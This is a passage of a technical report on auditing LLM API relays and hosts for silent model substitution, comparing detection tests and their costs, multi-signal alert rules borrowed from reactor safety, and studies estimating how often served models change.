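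For a new relay, the most relevant result is that harmless changes did not trigger false alarms from KBF. The researchers tested five models with added role instructions, retrieved documents and different temperatures. In 30 trials with the right model, KBF gave no false alarms, whereas model equality testing, a 2024 method that compares whole completions, gave 29. At the rate for model equality testing, nearly every honest relay with its own instructions would fail, and the share of alarms that are correct would fall from the 85% calculated above to about 26%, hardly better than guessing.

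KBF is also affordable. Building the question sets for six expensive models cost $7.07 in total. One audit then costs 24 cents for Claude Opus 4.6 and 67 cents for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested.

The same tolerance makes KBF poor at detecting compression. It flagged none of nine endpoints that served compressed copies of the right model, although a question-by-question comparison distinguished some of them from the original. It also missed 13 of 85 substitutions by a more expensive model, which matters less because a relay has little reason to make them. If the relay swaps the model for only some requests, a two-round version of the test detects the swap 95% of the time only when the share of swapped requests is at least 15% to 55%, depending on the models.

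Stored answers also become less reliable over time. All 16 models still matched theirs after seven weeks, but two failed at nine weeks, one of them narrowly. After about six months, GLM-5's rate of disagreement had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. This is a problem for audits triggered by configuration changes, because months may pass between address changes. The user should therefore ask the official model the questions again on the day of the audit, which roughly doubles the cost.

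### Two cheaper tests

Miao and colleagues published a cheaper test in October 2026 that uses five simple prompts, each asking the model to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from one model to another. An audit sends each prompt 50 times, 250 requests in all, and compares the counts with a stored reference of 1,000 answers per prompt.

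A chi-squared test, the standard test for whether two sets of counts could come from the same distribution, gives a p-value for each prompt. The method combines these J p-values into

T = (1/J) · Σ tan(180° · (½ − pⱼ)),

and converts T back into a single p-value, ½ − arctan(T)/180°. The tangent makes a very small p-value count for far more than an ordinary one. If one prompt gives 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, T is about 637 and the combined p-value is 0.0005. A simple average of the five would be 0.4, so the evidence from the one useful prompt would disappear.

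In tests of 240 pairings of 16 models, the average p-value was about 0.005 even for the hardest pairing, where Tencent's Hy3 answered in place of GLM-5.3. In a closer study of four models, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of these models costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the stored reference costs between 6 and 96 cents.

Those results apply when the relay uses the settings the user requested. The test often rejected the right model when its instructions or settings were changed. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer directly. GPT-6 Sol never passed after larger changes, such as an added persona. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less affected and passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes.

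Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, took a similar approach to companies that host open models. Their test asks for a random digit in 12 different contexts and repeats each request 50 times, for a total of 600 calls with one token of output each. The reference needs only 12 calls, because the official API returns the probability of each likely token directly. The test then measures how far the host's frequencies qᵢ are from the reference probabilities pᵢ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

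D = Σ qᵢ · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

and subtracts the amount that chance alone would produce. If the reference picks each of two digits half the time and the host picks one of them 70% of the time, D is about 0.08.

The researchers ran the test on DeepSeek V4 Flash at seven endpoints, for about a third of a cent each. DeepSeek's own endpoint scored almost exactly zero and passed. The six other hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and all failed.

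All six hosts failed the test, so it is hard to use for deciding whether to admit a new one. All six may have served another model, but this test can't identify the cause of a difference either. The scores also had little to do with quality. Aliyun, the host with the largest deviation, solved 45 of 89 command-line tasks, compared with 48 for the official endpoint and 53 for Ark, another host.

A second part of Ventor-QTest checks for occasional large deviations that an average would hide. Each host generates 20 sequences of 500 tokens, and the official model scores how surprising each token is. StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of the seven endpoints but the second-largest extreme deviation. This part needs 10,000 calls to the official model for each host, which is a lot for a check that has to finish before work can start.

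| Method | Requests to the endpoint | Cost of one audit | Needed from the reference | Main weakness at a new address |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| *KBF* | About 54 for GPT-6 Astra, with up to ten questions each | Up to $0.67 | Text answers | Misses compressed copies |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | $0.003–0.048 | 5,000 text answers | Often rejects the right model with added instructions |
| Wu, Ying and colleagues, first part | 600 | $0.0033 | Token probabilities | Rejected all six outside hosts, for unknown reasons |

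KBF is the best of the three for deciding whether to use a new relay, because it is the least likely to reject an honest one for a harmless difference. The other two are better for monitoring a relay after it has passed. The user can store its answers to the cheap prompts as a baseline and compare later answers against them. Sensitivity to small differences is useful at this stage because it helps detect changes.

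### When there is no trusted reference

Relay users without an official account may have no reference of their own, but the developer's website isn't the only possible source. *KBF* collected its references through the aggregator OpenRouter, with the provider fixed and fallback routing switched off. A user can also run an open model on a rented machine, and Miao and colleagues hosted two of their reference models themselves. Someone with official access can share a set of questions and answers, but once the set circulates widely, relay operators can learn to recognise it.

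Without a reference, the user can still compare the new endpoint with the old one, or with other relays that sell the same model. If the endpoints disagree, at least one is probably serving something different, but the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement is also weak evidence, because several relays may buy from the same supplier.

Some checks need only the address, key and model name. The open-source tool from API Relay Audit checks whether a supposed Claude model identifies itself as something else, whether streamed replies follow Anthropic's format, and whether there are signs that the relay has added hidden text to the request. It also asks the model to repeat software installation commands to see whether the relay alters them. These checks can expose a careless relay operator, but a competent one can imitate the format and correct the name.

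A user in this position should still record a baseline on the first day, so that later change audits are possible.

### Changes made by the provider

The main objection to this trigger is that it misses changes the provider makes. LiteLLM's *Budget Fallbacks* shows how easily this happens. The feature lets an administrator set a spending limit for one model on a key and list substitutes. In the example, the limit for Claude Haiku 4.5 is one cent a day, after which GPT-6.1 Sol answers the requests without any error message. The administrator can also edit the list later without issuing a new key.

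Relays have similar arrangements. APIYI advises customers to add one or two fallback groups to a key, so that traffic moves to another channel when the first is busy. An audit run when the first group is not busy tests only that group. Users can audit each fallback group separately before adding it, with a test key that uses only that group.

That remedy works only for routes the customer can choose. It doesn't help if the relay changes supplier behind a single group, or behaves well for a month and then starts to cheat.

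Defenders of the trigger can reply that it is meant for the moments when the user knows the risk has risen, not for such changes. Four changes of address a year, each with a 67-cent audit and a same-day check of the reference, would cost only about $5. A schedule can't replace the trigger at those moments, because even with a daily audit, the new relay would handle about half a day of real work, on average, before its first test.

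The reply is convincing for users who often change relays or keys, but much less so for those who rarely do. Someone who keeps the same relay, key and group for a year would run only one audit, on the first day.

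## The case for waiting until two or more signals coincide

A relay can swap the model while the address and key stay the same, but answers to the user's ordinary requests can still show signs of the change. Each answer has a response time, a length, a token count and a model name, and a swap often changes several of these at once. The user already has this data, so monitoring it costs almost nothing, and the user pays for an audit only when something looks odd.

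The data often looks odd for reasons other than a change in the model. These other causes disturb two signals at once less often than they disturb one, so waiting for two signals avoids most false triggers. The blog post *Why Your LLM Alerting Is Always Two Weeks Late* recommends this approach, partly because engineers tend to switch off a monitor that keeps raising false alarms.

### The signals and their innocent causes

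| Signal | How a swap could change it | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | A smaller model usually answers faster | Heavy load, a slow network, longer requests |
| Answer length | Some models write more than others | Users ask different questions |
| Refusal rate | Another model, or a hidden instruction, declines different requests | More requests on sensitive topics, or a new prompt that encourages refusals |
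| Reported tokens | A hidden instruction adds input, and another model may split text differently | Longer prompts, or a new way of counting cached text |
| Returned model name | A careless relay passes on the substitute's name | The relay adds a prefix or a date |
| Format errors | The substitute follows formatting instructions less reliably | The relay converts replies from one API format to another |

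Users can observe these signals without special access. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes GateScope, an auditing tool that examines answers, conversations, billing and response times through the same interface that ordinary customers use.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists answer length first among its indicators of silent model change. But the paper also says outputs can drift because users may start sending different requests or because longer prompts can make the answers worse. If a shop's customers start asking about a complicated refund policy, for example, an unchanged model will probably write longer answers. Comparing only requests of the same type removes some of this noise.

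The relay study by Wu and colleagues includes several ambiguous cases. One relay that sold Claude Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official API refused one. When the researchers left out the refusals, they found no difference between the relay's answers and the official ones, so a stricter refusal policy could explain the result even if the model was the same. The wording of the user's prompt can also affect accuracy. In an early pilot, the official Opus answered 6 of 40 questions correctly when the prompt told it to refuse questions it couldn't answer, and 20 of 40 without that instruction.

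Token counts and response formats are also ambiguous signals. One relay in the study reported about 59,500 more input tokens per request than the official API, most of them cached, which fits the coding software that the relay appears to wrap around each request. Three others reported between 97 and 355 fewer tokens for one of their models, which more likely reflects a different way of counting. One relay streamed its replies when the request asked for a complete reply, which is not evidence about the model.

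### Five signals on an ordinary day

A signal needs a threshold before it can fire. Suppose a program sends 100 requests a day and the model normally refuses 2% of them. If the user treats five or more refusals in a day as abnormal, the signal will fire falsely, by chance, on about 5% of days. If a swap raises the refusal rate to 5%, the signal will fire on 56% of days, but if the rate rises only to 3%, it will fire on 18%.

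Now suppose the user watches five signals: response time, answer length, refusals, reported tokens and format errors. Each fires falsely on 5% of days, and they are independent, meaning that a false signal from one doesn't make a false signal from another more likely. The chance that none fires on a given day is

0.95⁵ = 77.38%,

and the chance that exactly one fires is

5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 20.36%.

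At least one signal therefore fires on 22.6% of days, or about 83 days a year. Two or more fire on 2.26% of days, or about eight days a year. Requiring a second signal removes nine in ten false triggers.

The rule also misses more swaps. If a swap makes each signal fire with a probability of 0.5, at least one fires on 97% of days and at least two on 81%. If the probability is only 0.2, the figures are 67% and 26%. If the swap lasts and the days are independent, the rule would take 3.8 days on average to fire at 26% a day.

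In return, the user gets a more informative trigger. With the stronger swap, the two-signal rule is 36 times as likely to fire on a day with a swap as on a day without one (81% against 2.26%). The any-one rule is only about 4 times as likely.

If the daily readings follow a bell curve, the two-signal rule catches more swaps than making each threshold stricter and acting on any single signal. To bring the any-one rule's false alarms down to 2.26% of days, each signal would have to fire falsely on only 0.46% of days. That stricter rule would catch the stronger swap on 60% of days and the weaker one on 17%, compared with 81% and 26% for the two-signal rule.

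This advantage depends on the swap disturbing all five signals. If it always sets off one signal and does not affect the other four, the two-signal rule fires only when at least one of those four fires by chance, which happens on 18.5% of days. The 81% also assumes that the signals react independently to the swap. If they all fire together or not at all, the rule catches the stronger swap on only 50% of days.

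### Voting in reactors and radar

Engineers call this k-out-of-n voting, in which a system acts when at least k of its n detectors fire. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a two-out-of-four system. Four channels measure the pressure in part of a reactor's cooling system, and each trips above 2,385 pounds per square inch. If at least two trip, the system cuts power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core and shut the reactor down. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* explains, multiple sensors prevent one faulty sensor from shutting down a reactor that has no problem.

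*Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) reports that false shutdowns halt production, strain the equipment and create hazards during the restart. The same researchers' slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, explain the trade-off in a k-out-of-n system, which still acts when n − k detectors fail to react but does not act when k − 1 detectors fire falsely. A two-out-of-five rule can therefore tolerate three missing signals but only one false one.

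Radar and radio engineers worked out a similar method for finding weak signals in noise. Dillard (1970), in *Binary Detection of Randomly Occurring Signals*, a report for the US Navy, describes a detector with two thresholds. It first marks each reading as 1 or 0, depending on whether the reading exceeds a set level. It then counts the ones among the last N readings and reports a signal if there are at least V. If noise alone produces a 1 with probability p₀, the chance of a false alarm is

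α = Σ C(N, i) · p₀ⁱ · (1 − p₀)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = V to N,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i readings out of N. With N = 5, V = 2 and p₀ = 0.05, this gives the 2.26% calculated above.

To choose V, Dillard fixed the false-alarm rate and looked for the count that detected the most signals. The best count depended on how the readings varied, but hardly on how strong the signal was. A count that works well for one kind of signal can therefore be a poor choice for another, so two is not always the best count.

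The comparison with reactors is imperfect because a reactor's four channels all measure the same pressure. A real rise should trip all of them, so a lone signal probably comes from a broken sensor. But answer length and response time measure different things, and a model swap may affect only one of them. False signals can also have a different cause. When a relay is slow because it is busy, the measurement is correct but the interpretation is wrong, so better instruments wouldn't help.

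### When one cause disturbs two signals

Suppose a relay is sometimes overloaded. It answers slowly and cuts some replies short, which causes format errors. If this trips both signals on a further 3% of days, the two-signal rule's false alarm rate rises from 2.3% of days to 5.3%, or from eight days a year to 19. The any-one rule's rate rises only from 22.6% to about 25%.

Safety engineers have the same problem. For a two-out-of-three system, Lundteigen and Rausand approximate the rate of false trips from faults in the detectors as

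6 · [(1 − β)λ]² · t + βλ,

where λ is the rate at which one detector fires falsely, β is the share of those firings that come from a shared cause, and t is the repair time. The first term covers two separate faults that overlap by chance. If each detector fires falsely once in ten years, repairs take a day and β is 5%, this term comes to 0.00015 trips a year and the shared-cause term to 0.005. Shared causes would then account for 97% of the false trips, even though they cause only 5% of the faults in a single detector.

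Such failures have happened. Koshy, of the US nuclear regulator, describes a plant where one voltage spike disabled two of four backup power supplies. The other two were just as vulnerable and survived by luck.

In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish sudden shocks from stresses that build up over time. For a relay user, an overload is a shock, while prompts that grow longer every month are a slow stress that could raise response times and token counts together.

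The monitoring software can also be a shared cause. According to an NRC report, engineers could usually assume that shared failures in older analogue systems came from slow processes such as corrosion, but this no longer holds for systems with software. Similarly, a bug in the script that reads the replies could produce wrong lengths and false format errors on the same day.

The usual remedy is to take the signals from different sources. The reactor in the NRC manual has separate wiring and power for each channel and monitors several physical quantities as well as pressure. A relay user can't separate the equipment but can group signals that share likely causes. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes a reactor arrangement called "one out of two taken twice", which sorts four water-level sensors into two pairs and responds only when at least one sensor in each pair trips. In the overload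 example, the user could count response time and format errors as one vote.

An auditor could also wait for three signals. *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments* (2009), a paper on radio detectors, bases the number of votes on the correlation between detectors as well as their individual performance. The table compares the choices for the five signals.

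| Rule | False triggers if signals are independent | False triggers with overloads | Stronger swap caught on a given day | Weaker swap caught on a given day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any one signal | 22.6% | 25% | 97% | 67% |
| Any two | 2.3% | 5.3% | 81% | 26% |
| Any two, with response time and format errors as one vote | 2.0% | 2.4% | 78% | 24% |
| Any three | 0.1% | 0.5% | 50% | 6% |

Combining the two related signals is the better remedy here. It removes more than half of the false triggers and lowers the detection rate by only two or three percentage points. Requiring three signals removes even more false triggers, but the user then rarely detects the weaker swap.

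### How long "at the same time" lasts

The rule also needs a fixed time window. In the example, both signals had to fire on the same day. If the user keeps the same daily thresholds but accepts any two signals from the same week, each signal has seven chances to fire falsely, and two will coincide in 48% of weeks, compared with 15% under the same-day rule. The user should set the window in advance because, after one odd reading, a user who looks back far enough will eventually find another.

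A longer window can still be useful if the user adjusts the thresholds to match. Over a week, the program in the refusal example sends 700 requests, and 21 or more refusals would occur by chance in about 5% of weeks. If a swap raised the refusal rate from 2% to 3%, this weekly signal would fire in just over half of weeks, whereas the daily signal would fire on only 18% of days. Five weekly signals, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce about one false two-signal trigger a year, but the user may have to wait a week for enough data.

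Dillard found that the best window is usually about as long as the signal. A relay user doesn't know how long a swap will last, so it makes sense to run a daily rule for large changes and a weekly one for small, lasting changes. Running both rules produces more false triggers than running either alone.

### Weighted scores and exceptions

Simple voting treats all signals as equally reliable. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, a survey of methods for combining detectors, explain that counting votes is the best way to combine yes-or-no signals only if the signals are independent and equally reliable. If they are independent but differ in reliability, a weighted score is better. A signal that fires adds

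ln(d / f)

to the score, and a signal that stays silent adds

ln((1 − d) / (1 − f)),

where d is the chance that it fires during a swap and f is the chance that it fires falsely. The second number is negative for any useful signal, so silence counts as evidence against a swap.

Suppose there are four ordinary signals with d = 0.5 and f = 0.05, plus a fifth that has the same d but fires falsely on only one day in 1,000. An ordinary signal adds 2.3 when it fires, and the reliable one adds 6.2. The total score is −0.3 if one ordinary signal fires alone, 2.6 if only two ordinary signals fire, and 3.6 if the reliable signal fires alone. A user who would audit after two ordinary signals should therefore also audit after the reliable one alone.

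This is why the two-signal rule should have exceptions. A reply that names another company's model is a good candidate, since prefixes and dates don't explain it. Another is a jump of thousands of reported input tokens for an unchanged request, because the same model should normally count the same text the same way. An exception that gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 adds only about one unnecessary audit every three years.

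The weights are hard to set because users rarely know d. They can estimate f from a few quiet weeks, but measuring d requires swaps that they know about. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) found that, in this situation, simple counting always beat a more elaborate rule that used the known false-alarm rates. Another rule in the same paper came close to the best possible result, so extra information can help, but a more complicated formula doesn't always improve the result. Equal votes, with one or two exceptions, are a reasonable starting point.

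A signal can also disappear, for example if a relay stops reporting tokens. Abdelkader and colleagues point out that the threshold then needs adjusting. With four signals left, the two-signal rule raises a false alarm on only 1.4% of days, but it catches the stronger swap on 69% of days instead of 81%.

Practitioners sometimes cite an AUC of about 0.93 for weighted signals. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with drift scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The figure appears to come from Verma's blog post *Your LLM Is Lying to You Silently*, which is based on the author's own tests on 12 deployments. Verma calls the numbers directional estimates and doesn't publish the data. *Why Your LLM Alerting Is Always Two Weeks Late* links to that post and also gives 0.93, with different weights and no data. This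 is probably the same figure repeated, so it shouldn't count as a second result.

Verma combines answer length, the meaning of the answers, scores from a second model that grades them, and the refusal rate. Their stated false-positive rates are 4%, 7%, 12% and 2%, respectively. If these were daily rates and the signals were independent, at least one would fire falsely on 23% of days and at least two on 1.9%, figures close to those in the five-signal example.

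The weights are harder to justify. Refusals have the fewest false positives but get the lowest weight, 0.15, while the grading model gets 0.30. Under the formula above, refusals should get less weight than the grading model only if they catch swaps less than one-sixth as often, and the post gives no detection rates. The grading model also costs $15 to $40 a day by Verma's estimate, compared with about 7 cents a day for monitoring length and refusals together.

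### Token surpluses and wrong answers at 20 relays

The relay study by Wu and colleagues offers a small check on real services, since its second round compared reported input tokens as well as answers. Five relays reported more than 4,000 extra tokens for at least one model, and all five had also failed the accuracy comparison in both rounds.

Five of the six relays that failed in both rounds had the surplus. The sixth charged half the official price and gave clearly worse answers than the official Claude Opus 5 each time, but it had no surplus, so a rule that required the surplus and a second sign would have missed it.

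The match is weaker for individual models. Of the 35 combinations of relay and model in the second round, 11 failed the accuracy comparison. Only 4 of those 11 had the large surplus on the same questions, as did 1 of the 24 that passed. If failing the comparison roughly indicates a swap, the surplus appeared in 36% of swaps and 4% of other cases. These rates are similar to those in the five-signal example, but they come from very few cases, and a hidden instruction could cause both the surplus and the worse answers.

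Unwanted tool calls, which are a model's requests to run outside functions such as a web search, were another sign. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls although the request had forbidden them, and a fifth returned calls to a search tool that the request had not offered. All five failed the accuracy comparison for the same model in that round, including the relay without a token surplus. A rule requiring any two of the three signs would therefore have flagged that relay in the first round. The rule would have missed that relay in the second round, when no relay returned a tool call, though four of the five still failed on accuracy.

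The accuracy comparison requires test questions and official answers, so it is really an audit rather than a signal users get without extra work. The study mainly shows how well a token surplus predicts that an audit will fail. At the level of whole relays, it did so five times out of five. A user who sees thousands of unexplained tokens should therefore run the audit without waiting for a second signal.

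## How often models change behind an unchanged address and key

A configuration trigger misses silent model changes, which leave the address and key the same, so it is less useful if they are common.

Suppose a user moves to a new relay four times a year, and a quarter of new relay endpoints serve the wrong model, which is the lowest rate in the field studies described earlier. On average, one swap a year then comes with a new address. If silent changes add another s swaps a year, the trigger fires at the start of a share

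1 / (1 + s)

of all swaps. The share is 83% if s is 0.2, 50% if s is 1 and 25% if s is 3. For a user who stays with one relay and one key, every swap after the first day is silent.

Three studies help to estimate s. Two monitored companies that host models, and one tested relays twice.

### A test that needs one token

Before a language model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the answer. Chauvin and colleagues built an audit that uses these log probabilities to detect changes in the model. It sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output.

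The numbers reveal much more than the token does. Almost any change to a model's weights shifts them slightly, even if the answer stays the same. They also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because a server handles many customers' requests together and the mix affects the calculation. The test therefore compares averages. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the old sample and bᵢ is its average in the new one, the test calculates

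S = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where n is the number of different tokens in the two samples. A permutation test, like the one in Stability Monitor, then turns S into a p-value.

To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered copies of each of five open models by training them further, adding noise or deleting weights. The test reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.67 for model equality testing. It could often detect a single step of extra training.

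It also costs only $0.14 a year to sample hourly at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing and $332 for the algebra questions. These figures cover one answer to each prompt every hour, so a full comparison takes several hours. Running a complete model equality test every hour would cost about ten times the $146, or the $1,400 given earlier.

### 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints

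The low cost let Chauvin and colleagues query 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They followed many of the endpoints for only part of that time, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years (one endpoint monitored for one year). They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 changes per endpoint-year.

The researchers didn't know when the models had changed, so they set a strict threshold. Hourly tests over 42.8 endpoint-years amount to about 375,000 comparisons. Even a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 37 false changes, as many as they reported in total. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the returned tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

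At this threshold, the test loses most of the sensitivity it showed in the laboratory, and endpoints that are always unstable must shift more before a change is counted. The 37 changes are therefore probably an undercount, though some of them may not matter to users. At one endpoint, hosted by Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in how the software splits text. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model, so there were probably 35 separate events.

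| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Azure, Crusoe, Hyperbolic and DeepSeek together | 0.7 | 3 | 4.6 | 17 |

OpenAI's record of no changes is unlikely to be luck. At the overall rate, its endpoints would have had about six changes, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in 400. The true rate could still be as high as 0.43 a year (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The gap between Fireworks and Lambda is too small to show that one is more stable than the other.

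Open models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. Each host chooses the hardware, software and compression it uses to run such a model, and can change any of these without changing the model's name.

In June and July 2025, the researchers wrote to some of the providers about the changes they had suspected by then. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Nebius's statement makes it more believable that many of the detections were real, but no provider confirmed a particular one.

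If changes came at random at the overall rate, an endpoint would have a 58% chance of changing at least once in a year. At the Fireworks rate, the chance would be 89%.

### Prompts with two tied answers

Most APIs don't return log probabilities. For these, Chauvin and colleagues published B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) in 2026. It uses only the first token of the answer, with prompts chosen so that this token changes very easily.

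At a temperature of zero, a model should always give its top-scoring token. For most prompts, one token is clearly ahead, so a small change to the model doesn't change the answer. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, for first place, so even a tiny change to the model can change which token it gives.

The effect depends on the temperature, T. If two tokens lead and the first one's score is higher by d, the first appears with probability

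1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

When the two tokens have equal logits, each appears half the time. Suppose an update raises the first token's logit 0.01 above the second's. At a temperature of 1, the first token's share rises only to 50.25%, and a user would need tens of thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a handful of requests is enough.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any small change grows without limit if at least two tokens are tied for the highest score, but falls to zero if one token leads alone. Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should be extremely rare. This is probably because computers round the scores and the scores fluctuate slightly from one request to the next.

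Finding border inputs takes time but little money. B3IT sends short random prompts three times each at zero temperature and keeps those that get different answers. A search of 131 endpoints found at least one border input on 78% of them. To record a baseline, the user sends each chosen prompt 50 times. A later audit sends up to five of these prompts three times each, for at most 15 requests. In the laboratory tests, this gave an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly audits at GPT-4.1 prices.

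### Eight lasting changes in 23 days

The researchers looked for border inputs on an earlier set of 93 endpoints, found them on 53, and tested those once a day for 23 days, with only three answers per prompt. Even if the model hasn't changed, a prompt with two equally likely answers gives three identical ones a quarter of the time, so a single odd result is weak evidence of a change. They therefore counted only lasting changes, in which the distance from the baseline stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition.

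Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years is a rate of 2.4 a year, almost three times the 0.86 a year in the log-probability study. This may be too low, because a change counted only if it had four days on either side, which limited the count to about 16 of the 23 days. Adjusting for that gives 3.4 a year. With so few events, the estimate is uncertain, and the 95% interval around 2.4 runs from 1.0 to 4.7, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 for the log-probability study.

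One of the eight has a public explanation. It was the Together AI redirect of 29 January, described earlier, which sent requests for a Mistral model to one with about twice as many parameters. B3IT's detection of this change is good evidence that it can find a real replacement on a commercial service.

According to Together AI's *Changelog* (2026), the company redirected DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V3-0324 on 17 December 2025, then redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January 2026. Its deprecation policy page also lists an active redirect from the original DeepSeek-V3 to V3.1. A program that kept requesting DeepSeek-V3 would therefore have used three models in less than six weeks, with the same address and key throughout. Together AI also retired the Mistral customers' replacement model on 25 February, less than four weeks after moving them to it.

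Two of the other seven changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that these hosts may have made the same replacement as Together AI. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since all three had the same reason to retire an old version. If it is right, the two changes had a common cause and the eight events were not independent. The remaining five changes are unexplained and could be new models or new hardware, like the switch at Parasail that Stability Monitor detected.

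### Twenty relays, tested twice

Relays have more reasons than ordinary hosts to change models, and the best evidence on them comes from a study by Wu and colleagues. They found candidates by asking four chatbots for recommendations and by searching community lists and the web. Most of the relays had to offer an English interface and accept deposits of $15 or less by credit card or PayPal. The sample therefore leaves out relays that work only in Chinese or accept only cryptocurrency, which may behave differently.

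The researchers wrote 96 questions, which covered recent events, tasks that favour larger models, and problems at the limit of what the models could do. They put each question three times to the official GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and to three cheaper models. A question qualified if the official model answered correctly at least twice and at least two of the cheaper models each failed at least twice. They chose 25 questions for each official model and asked each relay every question five times, which gave up to 125 answers to compare with those of the official API.

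They flagged a relay's version of a model if its accuracy differed significantly from the official figure after correcting for the number of tests. They could also flag a difference of 20 percentage points or more on somewhat weaker evidence.

The first round ran from 2 to 9 October 2026. On 20 October, the researchers retested 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model against fresh official answers. Nine combinations were flagged in both rounds, 19 in neither, five only in the first and two only in the second. Seven of the 35 results, or 20%, therefore changed in 11 to 18 days.

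That doesn't mean 20% of the models changed. The table shows how far the official model's accuracy exceeded the relay's for the seven combinations. Wu and colleagues identify the relays only by number.

| Relay and model | Gap in first round (points) | Gap in second round (points) | Flag |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| R19, GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | Lost |
| R04, Claude Opus 5 | 8.0 | 5.6 | Lost |
| R14, Claude Opus 5 | 8.8 | 0.0 | Lost |
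| R08, GPT-6 Astra | 18.4 | 0.8 | Lost |
| R17, GPT-6 Astra | 24.0 | 3.2 | Lost |
| R12, Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 20.8 | Gained |
| R02, GPT-6 Astra | −2.4 | 24.8 | Gained |

The first three may well be noise. R04 lost its flag although its gap shrank by only 2.4 points. The official GPT-6 Astra's score varied by four points between collections, from 95.2% to 99.2%, with no relay involved. R19's first flag disappeared when the researchers applied the same correction for multiple tests to both rounds, which reduced the number of changed results from seven to six.

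The statistical test also treats the five answers to each question as independent, although a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. If all five always agreed, 125 answers would contain no more information than 25, and a five-point gap between two identical models would be quite ordinary, though gaps of 18 to 25 points would still be unusual.

Wu and colleagues did not run the official API against itself over the same interval, so nobody knows how many flags would change if the relays stayed the same. They repeated the test of GPT-6 Astra at relay R01 within the first round, and the gap was 18.3 points, compared with 16.5 the first time. One repetition is weak evidence, but it suggests that large gaps don't appear or disappear by chance within a few days.

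Something therefore probably changed at R02, R08 and R17. R12 differs because its gap disappears without the refusals described earlier, though a new refusal policy would also be a change to the serving set-up.

Even the three clearest cases don't show when a relay changed or how often. A relay that always splits its traffic between suppliers could give a good result one day and a bad one another, even if its operator changed nothing. A relay could also change and still be flagged in both rounds. R11's version of Claude Opus 5 was flagged both times, but its gap fell from 57 points to 28, so the relay may have replaced one poor service with another. The study's simulations suggest that substitutes closely resembling the official model could also have escaped the test in both rounds.

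The study tracked relays and models, not individual keys, and one relay disabled three of the researchers' keys after the model refused requests on safety grounds. The study is therefore better evidence about changes behind an unchanged address than behind an unchanged key.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| Study | Tests | Events | Endpoint-years | Events per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
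| Log-probability tracking | Hourly, 189 endpoints | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 |
| B3IT | Daily, 53 endpoints | 8 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | Twice, 35 combinations | 7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

The columns add up to 52 events in about 48 endpoint-years, or 1.1 per endpoint per year. That rate mostly reflects the log-probability study, which supplies 90% of the observation time.

It would also mix different kinds of event. New hardware can trigger either of the two monitoring methods without affecting the quality of the answers, while the relay study detects only changes in accuracy on 25 questions. If a relay switched models ten times between the study's two rounds, that would count as one change at most. Scaling a two-week result up to a year is therefore misleading, and the 4.8 in the table is the least reliable of the three rates.

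The two studies also monitored different endpoints. The log-probability study could use only APIs that return log probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did. B3IT monitored only endpoints with border inputs. Neither group is a random sample of hosts or provides much evidence about cheap relays.

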